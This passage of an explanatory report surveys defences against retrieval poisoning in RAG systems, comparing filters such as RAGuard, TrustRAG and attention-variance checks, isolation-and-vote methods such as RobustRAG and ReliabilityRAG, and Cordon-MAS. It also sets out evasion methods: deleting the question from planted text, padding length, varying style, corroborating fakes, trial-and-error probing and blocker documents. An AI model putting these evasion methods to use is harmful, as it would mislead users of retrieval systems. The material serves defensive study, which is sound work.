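A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Some attacks use strings of odd words that suit the search software, and these have a very high perplexity. But an attacker can also have a language model write a passage that reads normally. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the perplexities of planted and sound passages overlapped considerably. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a perplexity filter tested on questions from the Natural Questions dataset missed 41% of the planted passages and removed 70% of the sound ones.

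The RAGuard filter splits each passage in two. It removes the passage if either half is unusually surprising or if the difference between the halves is unusually high or low. It also removes passages that are too similar to the question, because attackers often repeat the question's wording to make the search rank their text highly. RAGuard measures a sample of 1,000 passages from the collection and sets each limit so that only the most extreme 2.5% fall outside it. There are four limits, two of them for the difference between halves, so up to 10% of sound passages could fail at least one.

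Attackers who plant several passages for one question often generate them together. The planted passages then resemble one another more closely than reliable passages by different writers do, so a filter can look for clusters of near-identical text.

A planted passage may also attract an abnormal share of the model's attention. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) add up the attention from the answer's words to each passage and convert the totals to percentages. Their attention-variance filter then calculates the variance of these percentages. With ten passages, the variance is 0 if each gets 10%, and it reaches the filter's threshold of 26.2 if one gets about a quarter of the attention and the others share the rest equally. Above the threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and recalculates. It stops when the variance is low enough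 or when it has removed as many passages as the designer expects an attacker to plant, which was one in ten in the main tests.

Without a filter, one planted passage made Llama 2, a 2023 model, give the attacker's answer on 88% of questions in the worst case. With the filter, Llama 2 gave that answer on at most 5% of questions. The filter also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of four to six percentage points. The researchers could not access GPT-4o's attention, so they measured the attention of a small open-weight model instead, and the filter still stopped most attacks.

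### TrustRAG's two stages

TrustRAG first looks for clusters and then has the answering model judge what is left.

In stage 1, TrustRAG uses an embedding model to compare the retrieved passages, as CrEst does, and divides them into two groups with a standard clustering method. It removes a group if its passages have very similar embeddings and share much of their wording. The wording test protects sound passages grouped with a single planted one, so stage 1 deliberately lets a lone planted passage through.

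Stage 2 has three steps:

1. The model writes up to 50 words about the question from memory, or "I don't know".
2. It combines this text with the remaining passages. The prompt tells it to leave out any that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or simply dictate an answer.
3. It compares the combined text with its own knowledge, decides which is more reliable and answers.

The table shows the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved per question.

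| Planted passages per question | No defence | Stage 1 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Stage 1 provided most of the defense against groups of planted passages, and stage 2 dealt with the single ones. But stage 2 depends heavily on what the model already knows. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly without any documents. When Zhou and colleagues left out the text written from memory, the success rate for a single planted passage rose from 9% to 34%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 50%. No model could remember Germain's hot-dog championship, so stage 2 would have had little knowledge to check it against.

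Varying the planted passages made stage 1 less effective. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several documents, 1% of the planted text got past it when each question had five near-identical passages, and 50% did when the researchers varied the passages' style and reasoning. For Mistral Nemo, another 2024 model, this variation raised the attack success rate after both stages from 4% to 18%. Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because varied passages evade the clustering but are worse at misleading the model.

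Stage 1 also discards a lot of sound text. With no attack, it removed 15% of the passages for Natural Questions, 18% for HotpotQA and 29% for MS MARCO, a set of search queries. Cheng and colleagues, who proposed a rival filter, measured higher rates of 21%, 33% and 47%. Still, Llama's accuracy on ordinary Natural Questions rose from 71% to 82% with both stages, probably because its memory made up for the missing passages.

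### When planted text no longer contains the question

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) argues that good results like these often depend on how researchers write the planted text. PoisonedRAG, the most cited attack, puts the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage, so a filter could get an excellent score just by checking for the question.

They compared ten defences on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 passages each, covering general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Seven of the defences were published methods, and the other three were settings of a detector they had trained themselves. For the general knowledge collection, they used the planted passages released by PoisonedRAG's creators, once as released and once with only the question deleted. The search still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages.

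Each cell of the table gives the share of planted passages that the filter missed, followed by its false-positive rate. In the last two rows, one filter checks little more than whether a passage contains the question and the other only counts the passage's words, so neither is a real defence.

| Filter | General | General, question deleted | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
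| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% | 55.1% / 0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 11.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 7.8% / 10.8% |
| TrustRAG, stage 1 | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% | 0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% | 0.4% / 14.7% |
| The researchers' own detector | 1.5% / 1.0% | 11.8% / 1.4% | 0% / 0% | 2.5% / 1.7% | 0.2% / 5.9% |
| Question check | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% | 0% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 29.8% | 7.7% / 2.9% |
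| Word count | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% |

Deleting the question raised RAGuard's miss rate from 0.191 to 0.763. Cheng and colleagues had tested RAGuard against two adaptive attacks they designed and concluded that it resisted both but, according to Kumar and Sahaym, had never tried leaving the question out.

The medical results are even less informative. Every planted passage was shorter than every sound one, so word count alone separated them perfectly. A perfect score on such text therefore doesn't show that a published filter can do more than count words.

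TrustRAG's stage 1 worked almost as well when the planted passages didn't include the question, because it looks for passages that resemble one another. But PoisonedRAG supplies five similar passages per question, which makes them easier to filter out. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results, planted text with the question filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG left the answering model with no passages at all for 84. The filter removed the planted text well, but it had almost no sound passages to distinguish from it.

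The researchers also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used planted text containing the target question, and five used text that stood out by its length or repetition. Choudhary and colleagues' evaluation is among these five because they repeated the false content twice within each planted passage. Two evaluations used other kinds of text without the question, and the published material on the remaining six was not enough to tell.

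Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the designers would deploy. This count slightly overstates the gap because it includes TrustRAG, whose paper reports the equivalent share of sound passages kept. Three evaluations tried removing the question, but they reported only how often the attack succeeded, not how many sound passages the filter removed.

### How a good ranking can hide a useless threshold

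Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a fixed threshold. Suppose in testing, planted passages score at least 0.9 and sound ones at most 0.2, so the designer sets the threshold at 0.5. An attacker then changes writing style, and three planted passages score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. All three still score higher than every sound passage, but the filter removes none of them.

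Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a planted passage scores as more suspicious than a sound one. It would be 1 both before and after the change, because it depends only on how the passages rank.

Kumar and Sahaym found a real case of this in their own detector. They added meaningless filler to the planted medical passages so that their length no longer revealed them. AUROC fell only from 1 to 0.953, but at its fixed threshold the detector went from missing none of the planted passages to missing 98.6%. With a threshold that removed 5% of sound passages, it would have missed 32.1%. TrustRAG's stage 1, which also uses fixed thresholds, went from missing none to missing 82.7%.

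The detector had learned that short passages were suspicious, so the extra length made the attacker's passages look less suspicious. A version that ignored length missed 2.6% of them. A different type of model, given the same information as the original detector, missed none, so the failure was not inevitable.

A designer could lower the threshold, but choosing a better one requires examples of the new attack. In a similar test that used ordinary prose as filler, Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold using only the scores of clean passages. This lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

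A better threshold would not have been enough to fix RAGuard's failure on the general collection. Deleting the question lowered its AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758, and even at a 5% false-positive rate it would have missed 79.6% of the planted text. When the researchers changed both the length and the wording of the medical passages, their own detector's AUROC fell to 0.503, which is about chance, so no threshold would make it useful. But these changes also weakened the attack, because the search retrieved only 18% of the altered passages.

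The paper lists several limits. It tested only 40 questions per collection, and its collections were far smaller than the usual millions of passages. For three of the four collections, the planted text was written for the study from published templates. All seven published defences were re-implemented, though the released code was also run for two. A mistake in one re-implementation gave that filter a very high false-positive rate in an earlier draft. The paper used one search model with no reranker and barely tested the effect on final answers. Its two warning signs, the presence of the question and unusual length, predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. It therefore presents the signs as a guide to which collections make filters look good, not to how a particular filter will do.

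These limits affect the exact percentages more than the main criticism. The test on the general collection used the attack's own released text, and deleting one sentence from it defeated a published filter.

### Ten planted passages among 10,000

The filter in the first section's example removed about 50 sound passages to catch nine of the ten bad ones among 1,000. When attacks are rarer, a filter removes more sound passages for each planted one it catches, even if its threshold is well chosen. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for each of 1,000 questions, and ten of those 10,000 passages are planted. With the same 90% catch rate and 5% false-positive rate, the filter removes nine planted passages and about 500 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of the passages it removes are planted.

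This problem doesn't show up in test collections because so much of their text is planted. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, between 9% and 75% of the passages that the filters examined were planted. At 75%, the same filter would remove 6,750 planted passages and 125 sound ones, so 98% of its removals would be correct.

In the rare-attack case, the system loses about one sound passage for every two questions. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because the other passages usually contain the same answer. When a set contained no planted text, their filter removed a passage 9% to 36% of the time. Since it could remove only one of the ten passages in each set, it lost at most 3.6% of the sound passages.

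But if only one or two sound passages contain the answer, the model pays most attention to those, so the attention filter may remove them. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that at least two sound passages support the right answer. The assumption fails when, for example, only one site has reported a new safety warning.

### Making attacks more expensive

In work first released in June 2025, Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. Their adaptive attacker knew the question, the other passages and the model's internal workings, and kept revising a planted passage until it produced the false answer without attracting so much attention. Against Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, these attacks succeeded on 10% to 35% of questions, averaging 22%.

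The researchers report that this is still below the rate for an undefended system, which is probably right. But the percentages are not directly comparable with their other results, because here the researchers tested only 20 questions per dataset and prioritized those on which earlier attacks had worked.

Their stronger argument is that the attacks take a lot of computing time. The slowest took an average of more than five hours per question on a high-end GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as an ordinary attack. Few attackers would also know exactly which other passages the system would retrieve. A filter that an expert can defeat may still stop the much larger number of people who would plant text if it were easy.

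Avoiding detection can take an attacker more time and also reduce how many planted passages the search retrieves. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with five planted passages per question, leaving the question out of the passages reduced the share retrieved from 96% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 36% on MS MARCO, but made almost no difference on HotpotQA.

These obstacles are less likely to deter attackers who have more to gain. Five hours of computing is a small expense for someone who wants to change what a chatbot recommends for a disease or how it describes a candidate. Some filters are also much easier to defeat. When Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector by trial and error, 97.7% of the planted passages got through. Their attacker learned only whether each version had passed, and needed at most 500 tries per passage. An attacker may be able to get similar feedback from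 a public chatbot by checking whether it cites the page, much as Germain revised his article after seeing the chatbots' answers.

### New collections and silent failures

A filter that works on one collection may be useless or harmful on another. With the same fixed thresholds, TrustRAG's stage 1 removed 1.4% of sound medical passages but 66.5% of sound financial ones, perhaps because financial reports use so much standard wording. The perplexity filter caught nearly all the planted medical text but none of the planted financial text.

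Testing a filter against only one change to the planted text can be just as misleading. Deleting the question from that text raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's detector by 0.9 percentage points on medical text and 42.1 points on financial text. Matching the text's length to that of ordinary passages raised the miss rate by 98.3 points on medical text and 1.4 points on financial text. A researcher who tested only the first change on the medical collection would have concluded that the detector was robust.

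An operator can correct part of this by adjusting the filter to each collection. RAGuard, which sets its limits from local passages, had a false-positive rate between 6% and 12% on all four collections. But the operator cannot learn from a sample of sound passages how many planted ones the filter will miss, because that depends on text an attacker has yet to write.

How well the filter works also depends on the model. Choudhary and colleagues set their threshold using Llama 2 and one dataset, and it worked reasonably well on most of the other models. But on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate was 20.3% with one setting of the filter, slightly higher than the 17.0% without it.

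A filter that has stopped working shows no sign of it in normal operation. When Kumar and Sahaym's detector missed 98.6% of the planted medical passages, it also removed no sound ones. An operator watching the number of removals would have seen few removals and no sign of an attack, and the user would have seen an ordinary answer with a citation. A filter that removes every passage, as TrustRAG often did, is equally hard to notice. The model may then answer from memory, and the user won't know that the search contributed nothing unless the system indicates this.

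Operators can check whether a filter misses planted passages by regularly adding harmless test passages to a copy of the collection and counting how many the filter removes. They should vary the length, wording and number of the test passages, and check the false-positive rate at the same threshold. These tests cover only the kinds of planted text that the operator has thought of, which is a reason to combine filters with other defences or to limit what an undetected passage can do.

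## Answering from passages read in isolation

A planted passage that gets past a filter can still determine the whole answer, because the model reads all the passages together. A system can limit the damage without finding the bad passage by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. With ten passages, one planted passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. The system then has to combine the answers so that a few bad ones can't decide the result.

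Simple voting among the answers from separate passages can guarantee the right result. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an attacker can alter at most two of the ten passages. If the original vote is 8 to 2 for the right answer, the worst the attacker can do is switch two of the majority votes, which leaves the right answer ahead 6 to 4. If the original vote is 7 to 3, the same attack produces a 5–5 tie. Each switched vote cuts the lead by two, so a safe lead has to be more than twice the number of passages the attacker can alter.

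A few altered passages can't change the winner of the vote, whatever the attacker writes in them. Content filters rely on traces that an attacker can learn to hide, but in a vote a persuasive passage counts no more than any other. However, voting also protects the original winner when it is false, for example when eight of the ten original passages repeat the same false rumour.

### Combining written answers

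Written answers are harder to count than votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has two ways around this. The first uses keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage has nothing relevant. Those replies drop out.
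2. Software extracts the keywords from the remaining answers and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
3. With ten passages, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers.
4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

A keyword is kept only if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers produced from the passages. If all ten passages produce an answer, the keyword has to appear in two answers, so one planted passage can't introduce a new word. If only five produce an answer, one appearance is enough, and the planted word gets through.

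The second method builds a single answer word by word. At each step, the model predicts the next word from each passage separately, and software adds up each word's probabilities. Suppose nine reliable passages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and its nearest rival 1.4. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any word, because a probability can't exceed 1, so it can raise the rival only to 2.4. For long answers, the leading word must also be ahead by a set margin. If it isn't, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages. The attacker can't control that word, but it may be wrong.

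The keyword method works with any model, while the second needs access to the model's word probabilities.

### What the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, with ten passages from Google for each. Without an attack, Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, answered 71% correctly with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary RAG. The keyword method's certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38 questions, no single planted passage could have made the answer wrong.

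The researchers got this figure without trying any attacks. For each question, they worked out which keywords would always survive, which never could, and which a planted passage could push over the threshold. They then had the model answer with every possible combination of the last group, and counted the question only if every answer was correct.

The 33 questions that the model answered correctly without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable. When the researchers planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question, accuracy was 72%, well above the certified 38%, and the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time. Without a defence, the figures were 16% and 80%. A cleverer attack might bring accuracy down towards 38%, but even an attacker who knows everything about the system can't push it below that with one passage, a guarantee that none of the content filters offers.

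The floor falls as more passages are planted, and it reaches zero when five of the ten are planted. Calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be sound, so an operator can certify a test set but not each live answer.

Part of the gap between 71% and 38% arises because free text is hard to combine. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where simple voting works, Mistral scored 81% without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71%. Thin majorities are another likely cause. *ReliabilityRAG* reports that in its version of the same 100 questions, only 26% of the retrieved passages contained the right answer word for word. When only two or three passages in ten support the right answer, one planted passage has a large effect.

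### Questions that need more than one passage

Suppose someone asks where the architect of a certain library was born. One passage names the architect and another gives the architect's birthplace, so a model that reads them separately can't answer from either.

Tests by Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show this weakness. In *RAGSentinel*, they compared RobustRAG with their own defence. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, RobustRAG lowered accuracy when there was no attack from 73% to 57% for Mistral-7B and from 76% to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On MS MARCO, where one passage is usually enough, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 82% to 87% and lowered Llama's from 86% to 79%. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

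Designers can also let the model read passages in groups. With groups of three, RobustRAG's second method recovered the seven points of accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA. But ten passages make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

Reading passages separately also takes longer. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Quan and colleagues measured a greater slowdown on Natural Questions, where RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds per question, compared with 0.49 seconds for ordinary RAG.

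Like scoring sources by agreement, RobustRAG disadvantages a page that is the only correct one, such as the first to report that a regulator has lowered the dose of a drug.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then gives the model the chosen passages to read together. Suppose the repair firm's chatbot retrieves five pages about a rival's pump. Pages 1 and 4 in the search results give the safety valve's opening pressure as 6 bar, pages 2 and 5 give it as 9 bar, and page 3 gives it only as below 10 bar.

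A small model compares the answers in pairs and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The pages that give 6 bar contradict the pages that give 9, while page 3 contradicts none of them. The largest sets without a contradiction are therefore pages 1, 3 and 4, and pages 2, 3 and 5. When sets are the same size, the software picks the one with the higher-ranked pages, so the language model answers from the full text of pages 1, 3 and 4.

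Search rank only breaks ties here. If a sixth page also gave 9 bar, pages 2, 3, 5 and 6 would be selected, even though that group excludes the top search result.

The table compares the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and ten passages per question. The planted passage contained an instruction to give a particular answer. The biographies are longer answers that GPT-4o scored out of 100.

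| Test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no attack | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| RealtimeQA, top result planted | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, tenth result planted | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, no attack | 81 | 61 | 80 |
| Biographies, top result planted | 66 | 60 | 78 |
| Biographies, tenth result planted | 10 | 61 | 79 |

RobustRAG protected the biographies from attack, but they were poor even without an attack because a list of keywords loses most of the detail. ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the quality of ordinary RAG.

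But its mathematical guarantee is weaker. *ReliabilityRAG* proves that if at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance of choosing a planted passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. In simulations with ten passages, that chance stayed near zero with up to about three planted passages.

The proof assumes that the checker's mistakes on different pairs are independent. Suppose one of ten passages is planted and contradicts the other nine, and the checker has a 20% chance of missing each contradiction. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all nine is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. But if an attacker finds wording that makes the checker miss one contradiction, the same wording will probably make it miss the others, so the chance of missing all nine could be close to 20%. RobustRAG's certificate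 doesn't require independence, because it depends only on how many passages the attacker controls.

A page would also pass the check if it led to a harmless answer when read by itself and misled the model only when other pages were present. This is because the checker compares the short answers, but the answering model reads the full passages.

Comparing every possible set takes too long when there are many passages. For 50 passages, ReliabilityRAG instead draws 20 random pairs, answers from each pair and looks for agreement among the answers. Each passage has a 10% lower chance of selection than the one ranked above it. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time when the malicious passage was ranked first and 1% when it was ranked last. The 1% rate is weaker evidence of robustness because the system had only about a 2% chance of reading the last passage at all.

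This design makes sense if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results. That is less likely to be true for subjects with little competition, such as Germain's hot dogs.

### Looking for a majority among vectors

Two methods from 2026 look for agreement without having the model answer ten times. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It converts each group to a vector and chooses the group whose vector is closest to a majority of the others. The answering model then receives a weighted average of the three chosen passages' vectors instead of their text.

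If one of the eight passages is planted, it appears in 21 groups, and the other 35, a majority, are clean. If two are planted, only 20 groups are clean and the argument no longer works. The main tests used a stated poisoning rate of 20%, which is between one and two planted passages out of eight.

PRA-RAG still did better than RobustRAG on MS MARCO with Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG and 7% of the time against RobustRAG. Accuracy under attack was 68% with PRA-RAG and 40% with RobustRAG. PRA-RAG also took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG.

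PRA-RAG's certificate is much less useful than RobustRAG's. It limits how far planted passages can rotate the vector, but it doesn't cover the answer the model then writes. The limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, and about 100 degrees for Vicuna-7B. Vectors at a right angle have no similarity by this measure, so limits this wide allow a very large change in meaning.

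RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, is closer to a filter. A separate small model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and RAGSentinel records how each passage changes that model's internal activity. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point among the results that a minority of unusual passages can't move far. The answering model reads only the passages nearest to this point, at most five of the ten.

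The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, no planted passage will get through. The most important are that planted passages are a minority and that their effect on the small model differs clearly from that of every sound passage. The second condition assumes much of what the method needs to establish, and the researchers acknowledge that some false passages may not meet it.

With one planted passage in ten, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded at most 11% of the time across three models, three datasets and three kinds of attack, compared with up to 40% for RobustRAG. But RAGSentinel also discards useful text, and with no attack it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MS MARCO from 86% to 72%. With four planted passages in ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. The planted passages were still a minority, as the proof requires, so one of its other conditions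 must have failed.

Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but could not query the small model. These attackers did only slightly better than ordinary ones. In practice, attackers may not lack that access for long, because the default small model, BGE-M3, is public and they could guess that a system uses it.

### Showing the answering model only approved claims

In all these methods, a model still writes answers directly from retrieved material. Cordon-MAS, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, separates the two jobs. One agent reads the documents and a different one answers, with two checks between them:

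1. The extractor reads each document and turns it into short claims. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes a card with the entries "Coltsfoot", "supports" and "sleep", plus the document it came from.
2. The auditor, which sees only the cards, gives each claim a risk score and rejects risky ones.
3. The gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

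The auditor's score is

risk = influence × (1 − support)

A claim's influence is how much the answer would change without it. Its support is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. A claim with an influence of 0.8 and no support scores 0.8, which is above the rejection limit of 0.65. If half the other claims agree with it, it scores 0.4 and passes.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS with DeepSeek-Chat on about 50 questions from each of five datasets. They planted documents written with Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write false text that survives a retrieval system's usual processing. The attack succeeded on 27.5% of questions without a defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS.

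The 2.1% is probably too optimistic. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check, the attack success rate was 2% in the main test but 46.9% on a new, larger sample of 100 questions, which the researchers consider more reliable. Adding a check of each claim's plausibility against the model's own knowledge lowered the rate to 26.5%, compared with 65.3% for the undefended system. Only 28% of the retrieved planted documents produced any claims, so some of the apparent protection may come from the extractor missing claims. A better extractor could let more planted claims reach the auditor.

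Cordon-MAS also answered only 60% of questions when nobody was attacking. Yu and colleagues estimate that it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answered every question and got about 53% right. These are averages, and the results differed greatly among the three datasets for which they measured correctness.

| Dataset | Ordinary RAG, correct | Cordon-MAS, answered | Cordon-MAS, correct out of all questions |
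|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 74% | 64% |
| MS MARCO | 67% | 79% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 50% | 39% |

Cordon-MAS answered only 40% of questions on HotpotQA. Like RobustRAG, it has trouble with facts spread over several documents, because its extractor reads each document separately.

Attackers can exploit the auditor's reliance on support by planting several documents that corroborate one another. When Yu and colleagues did this, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit, compared with 31.5% of single claims written to look like genuine ones. The plausibility check, like TrustRAG's second stage, helps only when the model already knows something about the subject.

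### Can a model read a lie without being influenced?

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could do the same. They told a single model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious information and reply "I don't know" if in doubt. On SciFact and Natural Questions, this lowered the attack success rate from 34% to 24%. A two-step version, in which the model first judged whether the documents were dangerous and ignored them if so, lowered it to 10%, compared with 0% for Cordon-MAS.

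Here too, the model detects a problem with a source and still relies on it. Yu and colleagues give an informal argument, not a proof, for why this happens. A language model computes each word of its answer from a weighted mix of everything before it, and it has to give a passage some weight in order to judge it. They argue that the passage has influenced the answer by then, and that no prompt can guarantee a weight of exactly zero.

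The premise is sound, and it is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from a prompt. But a passage can influence a model without changing its answer. One that lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 93% does no harm. Some influence is even desirable, since a model can't warn a user about a planted page that had no effect on it. In the earlier test of search agents, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the planted pages promoted.

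The argument also applies to the extractor, which has to read the planted document before writing its cards. Turning the text into a card removes its persuasive wording and any hidden instructions, but the card may still give the synthesizer the claim that coltsfoot supports sleep.

The researchers' results suggest that withholding the documents did little by itself. When they removed the auditor, the synthesizer still received only cards, but the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG in the main test. Removing only the gate raised it to 29%. Most of the protection therefore came from checking the claims. Separating the agents makes those checks easier to enforce, because a claim that the auditor rejects never reaches the synthesizer, whereas a model that reads everything can still use a claim it has flagged as unreliable.

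### Making the system refuse

Many of these defences sometimes decline to answer. The more harm a wrong answer would do, the more the user benefits from getting no answer instead.

Out of 100 ordinary questions, Cordon-MAS gets about 49 right and 11 wrong and declines 40, while ordinary RAG gets 53 right and 47 wrong. Giving up four right answers to avoid 36 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming that declining does neither good nor harm. On Natural Questions, Cordon-MAS gives up 27 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. These figures count partly correct answers as wrong, which favours Cordon-MAS because a little over half of ordinary RAG's failures in the three datasets were partly correct.

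A system can also refuse ordinary questions more often than attacked ones. In Yu and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG declined 27% of ordinary questions and 12% of attacked ones. On SciFact, the figures were 46% and 6%. A well-written planted document can look like better evidence than a set of genuine documents that disagree about the details.

An attacker may also want the system to refuse to answer. A manufacturer with a dangerous product, for example, only needs a chatbot to say that the evidence is unclear, not that the product is safe. Tan and colleagues describe an existing attack that uses a single "blocker" document to make a system refuse a particular question. When they tested it on PRA-RAG with six models and three datasets, it never lowered accuracy by more than eight points. RobustRAG should also cope well with a document that only produces an "I don't know", because it discards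 such replies before counting.

Systems that refuse to answer when passages disagree are easier to silence. In the earlier example of a vote among ten passages, an operator who wants to be sure that two altered passages haven't changed the winner should have the system answer only if the leading answer is more than four votes ahead. Without tampering, a vote of 8 to 2 meets this requirement. If an attacker alters one passage, the vote becomes 7 to 3 and the system declines to answer, whereas reversing the result would take four altered passages.

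Yu and colleagues' results suggest that attacks can make a system refuse to answer even when the attacker isn't trying to cause a refusal. The contradiction-checking prompt produced "I don't know" on 82% of attacked questions. The Cordon-MAS gate blocked 86% of attacked SciFact questions, while the whole system declined 26% of ordinary ones. The share of questions blocked or declined was higher under attack on all five datasets. The comparison is approximate because the 86% covers only attacked questions that reached the gate.

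None of these refusals counts towards the attack success rate, because Yu and colleagues score "I don't know" as a rejection of the false claim. A system could instead tell the user that seven pages give one answer and three give another. That would be more helpful, but it would repeat the attacker's claim, and under the scoring instructions even a hedged statement such as "some studies suggest" counts as a success for the attacker. A system therefore scores better by refusing than by explaining the disagreement.

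## What each approach leaves for an auditor to inspect

Suppose the repair firm's chatbot tells an engineer that the safety valve on a rival's pump opens at 9 bar, when it actually opens at 6. Before the firm can fix the mistake, someone has to find out whether the search missed the accurate pages, a filter removed them, or the model read them but relied on others, and the answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

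Outsiders can't tell whether the model or the retrieval pipeline discounted a source in any commercial chatbot. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin aimed at key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Google may have ranked the sites low, or its model may have recognized them as fake local news. Google could probably tell which if it kept the right records.

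### Replaying a filter's decision

A useful record of a filter's work contains the search query, every page the search returned, the rule and its threshold, the version of any list it used, and the pages it dropped. Suppose the repair firm's filter drops sites rated below 0.7, counts unrated sites as 0, and passes on the three remaining pages that best match the question. Its record for the wrong answer might look like this:

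| Page | Pressure given | Match with question | Site rating, list of 3 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dealer | 9 bar | 0.84 | 0.75 | Kept |
| Inspector's test report | 6 bar | 0.82 | None (0) | Dropped |
| Trade magazine | None | 0.77 | 0.80 | Kept |
| Forum post | 6 bar | 0.74 | 0.40 | Dropped |
| Second dealer | 9 bar | 0.70 | 0.72 | Kept |

An auditor can apply the rule to these five rows and get the same three pages, which shows that the software did what its designers intended. The auditor can then give the inspector's site a rating of 0.9 and find that the filter would have kept the first dealer, the inspector and the magazine. The filter therefore withheld an accurate report from the model because the site had no rating. The firm can also search its records for every other answer for which the filter removed a page from the same site.

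This replay recovers the text the model received. To learn how the model would have answered with the inspector's report included in its input, the auditor has to run it again.

The record also needs a copy of each page as the system read it. Germain edited his hot-dog article after seeing the chatbots' answers, so anyone who followed a saved link later would have found a different text.

If the firm has saved the detector behind a learned filter, an auditor can rerun it and get the same suspicion score for the same passage, say 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5. But the auditor can't tell from the score what made the passage suspicious. Kumar and Sahaym had to pad the planted passages to learn how much their own detector relied on length. An auditor can likewise change a passage's length or wording and see how the score changes. This is easier than studying an answering model, because the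 filter produces one number for each passage.

Users rarely see what a filter removed. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has a chatbot that answers only from sites it rates as generally reliable. NewsGuard says 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated qualify. It lets users look up any source's rating and describes the journalistic criteria behind the ratings. That is much more than most services disclose, but users still can't tell from a rating whether an excluded site had an article that would have changed the answer.

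### Counting citations

When the model does the discounting, an auditor has no rule to rerun. The easiest evidence for an outsider to collect is the list of pages an answer cites.

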